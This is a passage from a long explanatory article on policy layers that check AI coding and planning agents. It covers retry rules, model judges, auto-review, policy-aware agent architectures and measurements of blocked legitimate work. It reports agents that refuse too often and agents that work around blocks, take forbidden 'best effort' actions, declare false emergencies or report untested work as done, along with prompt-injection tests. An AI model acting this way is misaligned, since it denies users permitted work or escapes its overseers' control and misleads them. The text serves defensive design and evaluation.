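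On a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with planted instructions, TRIAD reduced successful attacks from 74.5% to 10.4%, averaged over four agents, and raised completed tasks from 28.5% to 68.6%. Most of the gain in completed tasks came from training the model that gives the verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained it on recorded runs with feedback written by a stronger model. When the same model ran in the same loop without this training, only about 5.5% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only about 26% of tasks because the model too often told them to refuse.

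An agent usually needed one more revision after its first "update". Of 1,885 such cases, 93.4% were settled in the next round and 4.1% in the one after, while 2.5% reached the limit of three attempts. A settled case could still end in a refusal.

### When the agent finds no permitted way

A layer that allows retries needs a rule for when they run out. JevAct gives the agent two revisions for a record change and one for a hand-off, then carries out the next proposal without checking it. This prevents an overcautious check from blocking a customer forever, but JevAct therefore cannot guarantee compliance. The guardrail in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' failures, instead blocks the call permanently after a set number of failed retries and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

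When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, it gives the agent a reason and instructs it to look for a safer path rather than try to get around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode stops the agent, and the user then approves actions by hand. If the agent is running without a user interface, auto mode ends the process instead.

Anthropic argues that retries make the judge's mistakes tolerable, because an agent can usually recover from a wrongly blocked action with one more attempt instead of losing the whole session. At the false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach twenty denials after about 5,000 actions on average. Three denials in a row are more likely than they would be if the errors were independent, because an agent will often follow a wrongly blocked action with a similar one.

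Asking a person to approve an action helps only if that person pays attention. In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline over a session is a good reason to ask rarely.

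The form of the approval request may matter too. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Plans also contain more to disagree with, so the gap probably overstates the difference in attention. Still, a developer can answer "Do you want to delete branches on the server?" more easily than she can judge a long command containing a pattern.

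A layer can also respond to repeated trouble by removing some of the agent's powers. Arkin and colleagues added such a mechanism to their robot. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its earlier estimate. Excess damage to civilians, among other things, raises a number that the researchers call "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. As the number passes each threshold, the system disables more of the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, until it can only do work such as reconnaissance. The number cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it. Similarly, after several denials, a coding agent could lose the ability to delete anything but still be allowed to edit files.

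### Redirecting the branch deletion

When the agent told to "clean up old branches" tries to delete them on the shared server, the layer could narrow the command to the developer's own machine. This does what she wanted if she meant the branches on her laptop, and the layer doesn't have to ask her. But if she meant the server, the old branches stay there, and she may lose local branches she wanted to keep, including some that exist nowhere else.

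The layer could instead substitute a reversible action, for example by saving a marker at the end of each server branch before deleting it, so that anyone could restore the branches. This preserves her purpose if she did mean the server and the only objection was the risk of permanent loss. It does not supply the missing authorisation, and a colleague may still find the branch he was working on gone.

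Refusing with a reason works well when part of the task is permitted. The layer might explain that the request does not mention the server and that deleting branches there would affect other people. The agent can then list the old server branches, with the author and date of the last change, and let the developer choose. She gets most of the work she wanted, and nobody loses anything while she decides. This works less well if the reason is only "destructive command", because the agent may look for a gentler-looking command that deletes the same branches.

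Asking the developer is the best option when two readings of her request lead to different results and a wrong guess would cause serious problems. The agent can ask in one short question whether she meant her laptop, the server or both. But if the agent is working overnight, nobody will answer until morning, so it should first do whatever does not depend on the answer.

Reminding the agent of what the user authorised helps if it has strayed from a clear request. If she had written "delete the old branches on my laptop", the reminder would be enough to turn the agent from the branches on the server back to those on her laptop. If she wrote "clean up old branches", repeating her words wouldn't help, because they don't say where the branches are.

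If the command came from an instruction planted in a web page, the layer should refuse it outright, since even a narrowed version would serve the attacker. It can then point the agent back to the developer's own request, though it's still unclear which branches she meant.

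## What should happen when the usage policy and the agent's goal conflict?

Sending an agent back for another plan makes sense only if the goal is acceptable and some permitted way of reaching it exists. Either condition can fail. Depending on where the conflict lies, the right outcome may be a refusal, another plan, an exception or a question to someone with authority.

### Four kinds of conflict

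Sometimes the usage policy prohibits the goal itself. Suppose an employee tells an agent to remove her name from a server's access logs before an audit. If the policy forbids altering logs, the agent cannot do this without breaking it, so the policy layer should refuse. The refusal should identify the prohibited result as well as the command.

More often the goal is legitimate but the usual means are prohibited. For example, a developer may need a statistics package from a website that the company's network blocks. The agent should then look for another route, and report back if there is none. Whether another route is acceptable depends on the purpose of the block. If the company only wants downloads to come from sites it has vetted, the agent can fetch the same package from one of those, but that download would defeat the purpose of the block if the company wants to keep the package off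 its machines.

A rule can also be broader than its purpose. A ban on deleting server branches, meant to stop people losing work, also covers merged branches, which can be deleted without losing any. An exception makes sense here, but the agent should not grant it to itself, because an agent trying to finish a task has an incentive to judge rules too broad. The author of the policy can write the exception in advance, or someone with authority can grant it when the case comes up. Until then, the policy layer should keep blocking the deletion, since the only harm is that merged branches stay on the server.

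Two rules can conflict so that no option complies with both. Suppose a privacy rule requires an agent to delete a former customer's records within 30 days, another rule forbids deleting anything connected with a lawsuit, and the customer is suing. A policy layer that can only block actions will block the deletion and break the privacy rule, even though nobody has decided that this is the lesser breach. The agent should ask whoever is responsible for both rules. If no answer comes in time, it should choose a reversible option, such as keeping the records but locking access to them.

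Permission for an action has to come from someone with authority over whatever the action affects. A user chooses the goal, but that alone doesn't make it legitimate. For example, a developer can approve deleting her own branches but not her colleague's, and the company that runs the server can overrule her on both. The agent has no authority to give that permission, even when it is right about what a rule is for.

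### Legitimate tasks in a restricted environment

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) studies what coding agents do when restrictions remove the usual route to a legitimate goal. Twelve agents attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing benchmark, three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had full control of its machine and open internet access. At the middle level, it worked as an ordinary user without administrator rights. The strictest level also limited it to a fixed list of websites and let it write only to a few folders.

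The paper calls its evaluation "policy-graded" after these levels. It scores agents on completed tasks and cost, but not on compliance, because the operating system enforced the restrictions whatever the agent tried. The agents weren't told the rules, so they discovered each limit when something failed, such as when a blocked website returned a bare error code.

The researchers first checked which tasks were possible at the strictest level. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked. For another 32, they wrote new solutions that stayed within the restrictions. The remaining seven had no permitted solution because the policy forbade something the task required.

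Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level than at the loosest. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its costs rose by only 21%. Small differences between agents are unreliable because each task was attempted only three times.

On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the extra failures came from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Agents still rarely gave up early (2.7% of runs, up from 2.4%), but timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%.

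The researchers read 200 runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna attempted two of the tasks at the strictest level. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling software from source when it could not install it the usual way.

Such persistence makes sense when a permitted solution exists, but it is wasted on the seven impossible tasks. An agent should stop and ask for wider access on those tasks, yet the benchmark would count that as a failure. The agents also could hardly tell the two situations apart, because both produce the same error message. A policy layer that gives a reason with each refusal could help, if it can detect whether an alternative exists.

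On one task, the conflict arose because the goal's stated test required a tool to be in a particular folder, although the task only needed the tool to work. Agents had built the tool in a folder they were allowed to use, but the benchmark's automatic check looked for it only in a folder they could not write to. When Davidovich and colleagues widened the check, success at the strictest level rose from zero to 80.6%.

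### Permissions and obligations in APIA

An agent that knows the usage policy can plan around a restriction before running into it. Meyer and Inclezan (2021) designed such an agent in *APIA*, short for "Architecture for Policy-aware Intentional Agents". An intentional agent commits to a plan and pursues it over many steps. Earlier intentional agents either ignored the rules or treated every forbidden action as impossible, even when that did harm.

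APIA's rules can permit an action, forbid it, require it or require the agent to refrain from it. Each rule can have conditions. A rule marked "normally" has exceptions, and a "prefer" statement settles which of two such rules wins. The following policy for a robot that moves between rooms comes from later work by Inclezan's group:

`d1: normally obl(¬enter(a, r)) if fire(r)`

`d2: normally ¬obl(¬enter(a, r)) if fire(r), wearing_prot_equip(a)`

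`prefer(d2, d1)`

Here "obl" means "obliged to" and "¬" means "not". The first rule obliges the robot *a* to stay out of any room *r* that is on fire. The second lifts that obligation if the robot is wearing protective equipment, and the last line gives the second rule priority. The first rule alone would apply more broadly than its purpose requires, so the author wrote the exception in advance.

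APIA distinguishes lifting an obligation from giving permission. A plan is strongly compliant if the rules explicitly permit every action in it, weakly compliant if they forbid none of its actions but don't explicitly permit all of them, and non-compliant if they forbid any. Strong and weak compliance also require the plan to meet all obligations. Entering the burning room with protective equipment is therefore only weakly compliant unless another rule permits it.

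The agent's controller, the person who sets its goals, can make compliance part of a goal by asking for `policy_compliant(f)` instead of just the result *f*. This goal is achieved only if *f* is true and the plan has stayed above the compliance level the controller chose. If a plan would fall below that level, the agent treats it as futile and looks for another.

Meyer and Inclezan also let the controller decide what happens when no fully compliant plan exists. A "paranoid" agent then does nothing, because it accepts only actions that the rules explicitly permit. A "cautious" agent prefers explicitly permitted actions but will take ones that the rules don't mention. A "best effort" agent will even take forbidden actions if nothing else reaches the goal. The controller can separately set how strictly the agent follows duties to act and duties to refrain. For example, it can let the agent skip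 a required action as a last resort but never do what it has a duty to refrain from.

When one strict rule requires an action that another strict rule forbids, APIA declares the whole policy inconsistent instead of resolving the conflict, as *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) explains. For the customer's records, this would alert the policy's author to the clash between the privacy rule and the lawsuit rule, but it wouldn't tell the agent what to do with the records.

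### Ranking compliance against the goal

APIA sorts whole plans into a few classes, so it has trouble comparing plans that mix permitted, unmentioned and forbidden steps. Harders and Inclezan began to rank such plans in 2023. According to *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), their framework had three behaviour modes, called safe, normal and risky. The risky agent disregarded the rules but did not go out of its way to break them. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala (2024), in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let the controller define such modes by ordering measures such as a plan's length and its share of permitted steps. They supply five ready-made modes:

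- A paranoid agent accepts only explicitly permitted steps and takes the shortest plan made of them.
- A cautious agent rejects forbidden steps, then looks for the highest percentage of explicitly permitted ones. Length comes last.
- A pragmatic agent also rejects forbidden steps, but puts length first.
- A lazy agent meets its obligations, then looks for the lowest percentage of forbidden steps, and after that for the shortest plan.
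- A non-conforming agent takes the shortest plan, whatever the rules.

In the worked example, an agent's goal is to get from room 1 to room 3, and it has four plans to choose from. The rules impose no relevant obligations.

| Rooms entered | Steps | Status under the rules | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 3 | 4 | Every step explicitly permitted | Paranoid, cautious |
| 4, 5, 2, 3 | 4 | One step not mentioned | None |
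| 2, 3 | 2 | Nothing forbidden, but not every step explicitly permitted | Pragmatic, lazy, non-conforming |
| 2, 5, 6, 3 | 4 | One step forbidden | None |

The cautious agent walks twice as far as the pragmatic one to avoid a step that nobody has forbidden. The non-conforming agent breaks no rule either, but only because the shortest route contains no forbidden step. If the rules banned the step from room 1 to room 2, this agent would still take it, while the other four would take the first route.

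In tests on larger problems, the results depended heavily on what the policy stated explicitly. In eleven traffic scenarios, the paranoid agent never found a plan, because traffic rules mostly list what drivers must not do. Some plans from the cautious and pragmatic agents had the car drive at 5 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 25. This broke no rule, but it could have caused a traffic jam or provoked other drivers into doing something dangerous.

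Comparing plans by percentage can also lead an agent to choose a bad one. In one building scenario, the cautious agent took ten steps where the pragmatic one took four, including a detour to unlock a door, because extra permitted steps raised its percentage of permitted steps. The lazy mode has a worse version of this fault, since a lazy agent would choose a ten-step plan with two forbidden steps (20%) over a three-step plan with one (33%).

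*Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (2023) adds up the penalties for each plan's policy breaches and has the agent choose the plan with the lowest total. Adding permitted steps to a plan cannot lower its total, and a serious breach can carry a larger penalty than a trivial one.

That framework makes an exception for emergencies such as saving a life, when the agent may ignore the total. Inclezan and colleagues likewise suggest the non-conforming mode for a rescue in which a compliant plan might take too long. They mention an architecture in which the controller or the agent can change modes while a plan is under way. Letting the agent do so is risky, because it could declare an emergency whenever a rule blocked its goal. An outer layer should accept the change only from the controller, or on evidence that the agent cannot produce itself, such as a signal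 from a fire alarm.

### GRACE: separating moral reasoning from the goal

Behaviour modes rank compliance and progress towards the goal within one decision. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue for separating the two. If a single strategy handles both, nobody can see why the agent chose an action, and the people it affects have no stated reason that they could dispute. Testers also have to verify the whole agent instead of one part, and rules that are only implicit in a strategy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.

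GRACE has three modules. The moral module decides which types of action are permissible, such as reporting a risk. The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action of a permissible type, such as calling a particular number. The guard checks that action before it takes effect and can block it. An outside "moral advisor", such as a user, an overseer or a committee of experts, corrects the system after a bad decision and has the final say.

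The moral module stores reasons, each of which links a kind of fact to a type of action, and it can rank one reason above another. Jahn and colleagues show how this works with an imaginary therapy assistant, which they don't recommend building yet:

1. The assistant starts with two reasons. It should protect sensitive data, and it should follow a patient's express wishes. If the two clash, the patient's wish comes first.
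2. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive and he has expressed no wish, so the only reason that applies is privacy. The assistant therefore does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the module adds this as a new reason that outranks privacy.
3. The patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The risk of harm and the patient's wish both outrank privacy, but neither outranks the other. The moral module passes on both reporting and not intervening as permissible, and the decision-making module chooses between them. It may consider how great the danger is and whether an intervention would work.
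4. If the decision-making module proposes a call to report the danger, the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

The ranking makes the assistant's reasoning easy to inspect and correct. A clinician can see that it stayed silent to protect privacy and can change that priority alone. But the correction comes only after the assistant has failed a patient, and one failure may be fatal.

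Letting the decision-making module choose whether to honor the patient's request also undoes part of the separation. Whether to respect the wish of someone in danger is a moral question, and this module exists to pursue the assistant's goal. If its training had rewarded it for keeping patients in conversation, it might not alert a clinician for that reason. Jahn and colleagues value the module's flexibility in cases that the stored reasons don't settle. A designer could instead have the assistant alert a clinician at once whenever a clash is unresolved.

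The choice of advisor matters just as much. If the patient were the advisor, he could rank his wish above the report, whereas a clinic would probably rank the report higher. Whoever deploys GRACE makes that choice. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations but have not yet evaluated the full system, including how much its moral guidance reduces the agent's performance.

### When no option satisfies every rule

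Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* that rule-writing and training cannot remove every conflict in advance. An agent will eventually face a situation where every available course of action breaks some rule, order or norm. It must then construct new courses of action, evaluate them and justify its choice.

Some conflicts come from the rules themselves, which may contradict each other or appeal to values that can't be measured on the same scale. Designers can often find these before deployment. Other conflicts depend on the situation. Two duties may require the same time or space, fulfilling one duty may make another impossible, or the agent may know too little to tell which action complies. Jones and colleagues focus on these situational conflicts because nobody can list every combination of rules and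 circumstances.

In one example, a simulated drone ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles away, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still reach port, but searching also uses fuel. The ship could decide by weighing the value of a rescue against the value of returning on time. Over 1,000 simulated voyages, a well-chosen weighting seemed to give a good balance, but it sometimes made the ship turn for port after spotting the sailor. This violates the norm that rescue becomes a duty once the person is in sight. A strategy that never abandoned a spotted sailor achieved nearly the same balance.

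An outer layer could enforce this norm with one fixed rule, so the agent may not have to work it out at sea. But the example shows that a designer who looks only at averages can easily miss such a rule.

In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the drone ship can reach only one in time. The same duty of protection applies to all four ships, so ranking the rules doesn't determine which one to protect. Choosing the ship with the highest expected saving in ransom worked better than choosing the nearest or the most valuable one, which is unsurprising because the simulation measured success by the ransom saved.

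In a variation of this case, the drone ship's command reports that more merchant ships now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. If the drone ship ignores the report, it will waste help on some ships that can defend themselves. It should give much less weight to an anonymous post with the same content.

Jones and colleagues also describe a ship that sights an unidentified object adrift, which it would normally have to inspect, while pirates are attacking. The ship sends a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates and inspects the object later. The agent resolves the conflict by finding a new use for equipment meant for tracking lifeboats. A layer that only compares proposed actions with rules would not have produced this solution.

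Jones and colleagues establish less about which choices people would approve, because they did not ask anyone what the ship should do. They also assume that the agent already has the relevant knowledge. They consider the listed kinds of knowledge necessary, but do not claim that these are sufficient for every conflict.

Their argument is a problem for GRACE when the facts that settle a moral question emerge only during planning. A moral module that had to choose between the pirates and the drifting object might pick one without the planning that would show the ship could deal with both. But an agent that justifies its own departures from the rules may argue persuasively for a bad one. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its model judge for the same reason.

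The agent can construct the options and list the rules each would break, the policy layer can check what it can of that list, and a person with authority can choose. For the former customer's records, the agent might offer to delete them, keep them or lock them until the lawsuit ends. When a ship is out of radio contact, the agent can't ask anyone, so the commander has to decide before the ship sails that rescuing a sailor in sight takes priority over an order to return. The layer can then hold the agent to that decision.

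## How much legitimate work does a layer obstruct?

A policy layer will sometimes block an action that nobody wanted to forbid. The agent then has to find another way, ask someone or give up. This affects safety as well as convenience, because people tend to switch off a layer that gets in their way.

### False positives against misses

A model judge needs a threshold for blocking actions. Suppose it scores the danger of every action from 0 to 10 and blocks anything above 7. Lowering the threshold to 4 would stop more prohibited actions, but also more permissible ones, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The judge often has too little information to tell, for example, whether deleting a branch is what the developer asked for or would be a disaster.

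The two-stage judge in Claude Code's auto mode shows how large this tradeoff can be. Anthropic tested it on ordinary calls, overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first stage flagged, but it can't block actions that the first stage allowed. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage flagged 850, and the second stage released about 810 of them. It also let through about five more of the 52 overeager actions than the first stage alone would have.

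With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage, so the judge may do worse on new ones. The company considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully.

### From single actions to whole tasks

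A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long task gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

More than half of such tasks would therefore run into at least one false block. With the first stage alone, each task would run into 17 false blocks on average.

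Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that misclassifies one command in a project is likely to misclassify the next similar one. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a task with 200 checks has 0.8 false blocks on average. If these were independent, about half of all tasks would have at least one, which might mean only a quick retry. If they always came in groups of four, only about 18% of tasks would have any, but auto mode could halt those tasks, since it stops the agent after three denials in a row.

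Figures from real sessions are scarce. Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so the share of sessions with a mistaken denial should be lower. The figure doesn't show how long the sessions were or how many of them the denials halted.

### How many blocks are correct?

Even an accurate judge can be wrong most of the times it blocks something, if prohibited actions are rare. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is prohibited. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are then prohibited and 99,900 are permissible. With a miss rate of 17%, the judge blocks 83 of the prohibited ones. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 400 permissible ones. The share of blocks that are correct is

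83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%.

When one action in 1,000 is prohibited, the share of the two stages' blocks that are correct equals the miss rate only by coincidence. The first stage alone would be right in only about 1% of its blocks. If one action in 100 were prohibited, both stages together would be right in about 68% of their blocks.

A layer can be worthwhile even if few of its blocks are correct. If each wrong block delays work by a minute, the 400 wrong ones add up to less than seven hours, which is a small loss compared with saving even one production database. But a developer who finds that five out of six blocks are mistaken may override the sixth without reading it.

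### Would a person do better?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests as they pile up. The high approval rates among Claude Code users are weak evidence of this on their own, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because every tester was shown one command that they clearly should have refused.

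The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved. It missed 116, and the testers stopped only six of those, so adding these testers as a second check would still have let 110 through.

The setting was artificial because the testers had no project of their own at stake and knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. More importantly for measuring obstruction, Anthropic reported no comparison on harmless commands, and a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test.

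Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. The data come from people's own work, but users chose their mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks, and a language model graded the harm.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users of Codex, its coding agent, had allowed every command that begins with "python", and that one user had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

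### Checking only at the edge of a sandbox

Codex needs fewer checks because, by default, it confines the agent to a sandbox. There the agent can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands without review, but it cannot use the network. The agent must ask for approval to go beyond the sandbox, and a second agent can now answer in the user's place.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's own account of this reviewer, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

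The seven denials are 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. A rate per action therefore means little unless it's clear which actions it counts, and the 1% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%. The three stops are a better measure of how much the reviewer will disturb a developer's work.

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. Some of its denials may have been right, since users approve nearly everything. On synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of a set of prompt injections. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a commercial interest in good figures, but it warns that the reviewer offers no guarantee and that testers misled it into approving commands.

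According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, a user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks it again and can still refuse. For users who see too many reviews, the page recommends adjusting the sandbox, for example by adding a scratch folder or allowing one test command. These changes remove needless checks without making the reviewer more lenient about everything else.

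A sandbox can also obstruct work by itself. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, on 23 programming tasks with planted attacks. All six used the same language model and were tested with each protection on and off. Cutting off the network reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8% but lowered performance on the legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode reduced the attack success rate from 8.3% to 0.8% and lowered performance by 34 points.

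These protections reduce performance substantially because legitimate work and attacks need the same capabilities. Blocking network access stops an agent from uploading stolen files, but also from downloading a missing package. In the same tests, lists of allowed commands reduced performance only slightly, and lists of forbidden commands even coincided with a gain, presumably because both can be more selective. Codex's arrangement should obstruct less work than a closed network, since the agent can ask for an exception, but the reviewer then has to judge whether the download is legitimate.

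### Harder tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. It used 128 prompts that asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear stored files. The permitted targets had close neighbours that the agent was not supposed to touch, such as a colleague's job with a similar name.

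The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 93 of them without consulting its judge because they were edits inside the project folder. The other 160 comprised 69 permissible actions, of which the judge blocked 22 (31.9%), and 91 prohibited ones, of which it failed to block 64 (70.3%).

These rates are far worse than 0.4% and 17%, but they don't contradict them, because Ji and colleagues chose hard calls, while an average over real traffic includes thousands of easy ones. A developer whose work often involves shared systems and similar names should expect rates in between.

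Auto mode also blocked a larger share of permissible actions on high-impact systems (34.8%) than on low-impact ones (9.2%). Extra caution makes sense when more is at stake, but it achieved little, because the miss rate was still 74.7% on high-impact systems, compared with 88.1% on low-impact ones.

The share of permissible actions blocked can overstate how much legitimate work a layer obstructs. In tasks that involved restarting services, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 permissible actions, yet the share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 43.8% without permission checks to 59.4% with them. The agent retried blocked commands one at a time, so a single obstacle could count several times. Across all the tasks, safe completion rose from 29.7% to 32.8%. This is an increase of four tasks out of 128, with one run each, so it may be due to chance.

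*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell harmful commands from harmless ones that look the same. In each of its 102 tasks, a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is always a mistake.

Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmless twins but let harm occur in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Its false positive rate was low because it rarely blocked anything in this test. Wu and colleagues ran its judge on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results might have been different with Anthropic's own model.

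Their own layer, Caper, gives the judge more information. It saves the state of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there and writes a short report of what happened, such as which files changed. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

Without the report, Caper's judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, the judge blocked only 1.0% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. When the same model instead had to predict the effects from the command and the files the command referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

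Giving the judge better evidence can therefore sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving its limit only trades one for the other. The method works only for effects that the layer can undo. Caper cannot, for example, send an email to see the consequences and then take it back. Wu and colleagues also designed the benchmark around hidden effects, which are what their layer reveals.

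### When a check helps the agent succeed

Blocking an action can also save a task. In the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, the booking system cancels any reservation the agent names, even if the airline's rules forbid it. The agent sees a successful cancellation, but the final database is wrong and the benchmark counts the task as failed. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent in this way.

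They added four gates, small fixed programs that compare a proposed call with the database before it runs, without using a language model. The gates check whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before changing it. When a gate rejects a call, it returns a reason to the agent.

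Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task showed almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could be due to chance. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 runs, and agents without them solved it in at most one, because the gate relies on the database instead of the customer's story.

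The gain depends partly on how the benchmark defines success. The benchmark counts a forbidden cancellation as a failed task, so preventing one can turn a failure into a success even if the customer doesn't get what she wanted. That is the right result for the airline, but it makes the gain weaker evidence that a layer helps an agent reach goals unrelated to the rules.

The gates did not always help. In one task they repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs. Of the baggage gate's 42 blocks, 40 were wrong, so fixed rules need auditing too. In τ²-Bench's shop tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs, which could be chance. A faulty gate there blocked corrected calls that the shop's own tools would have accepted.

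With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test. Results got worse on three tasks in which gates intervened. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates for the same airline rules and tasks they used to test them. They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Yet removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, so its share of the gain remains uncertain.

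### What a fair measure would count

The best way to measure obstruction is to run the same permissible tasks with and without the layer and compare what the user gets. Abandoned tasks are the most obvious sign of obstruction, but they don't show up in some scores. On SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can lead to harm, Wu and colleagues count both a safely completed task and a safe refusal as a "safe outcome". Caper's safe outcomes barely changed, from 66.6% without a layer to 67.8% with it, but safe completions fell from 57.4% to 48.6% and refusals roughly doubled. Some SABER requests are dangerous enough to deserve a refusal, but the difference matters greatly to a developer with a harmless request.

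A layer delays work both when it runs checks and when it waits for a person to answer. Caper's judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, so approval would add about 11 minutes to a 200-command task even if the judge made no mistakes. A single question asked at midnight can delay a task by eight hours if nobody answers until morning.

Working around a restriction takes extra computing time and money, even when the agent finishes its task. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, which model was least affected depended on whether one measured success or cost. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least under restrictions, but its costs more than doubled. GPT-5.6 Luna's costs rose the least, by 16%, but its success rate fell by 18 points.

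An agent may also finish the task with a worse result. If the layer stops it from running the tests, it may hand over untested code and report the task as done. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Caper blocked a harmful deployment tool, and the agent copied the program's files into place itself. This worked, but a real deployment tool might also have updated settings that a plain copy leaves out. A test that records only "completed" or "failed" can miss these problems, so someone has to inspect the work.

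The comparison also depends on what the developer would do without the layer. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Those users have presumably avoided many manual approvals, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the judge slows an agent compared with no checks. Enthusiastic users may also have adopted auto mode first. Randomly assigning developers to auto mode or manual approval would separate the effect of the layer from the habits of the people who choose it.

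## What does an agent learn when it is trained inside the layer?

A policy layer can check an agent's actions while the agent is still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its strategy to earn more. The layer keeps early mistakes from doing damage. It also changes what the agent learns, because the reward may come from an action the layer substituted for the one the agent proposed.

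### Crediting the proposal or the action carried out

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A would earn 10, but the usage policy prohibits it. Action B is permitted and earns 4. Whenever the agent proposes A, the layer carries out B instead.

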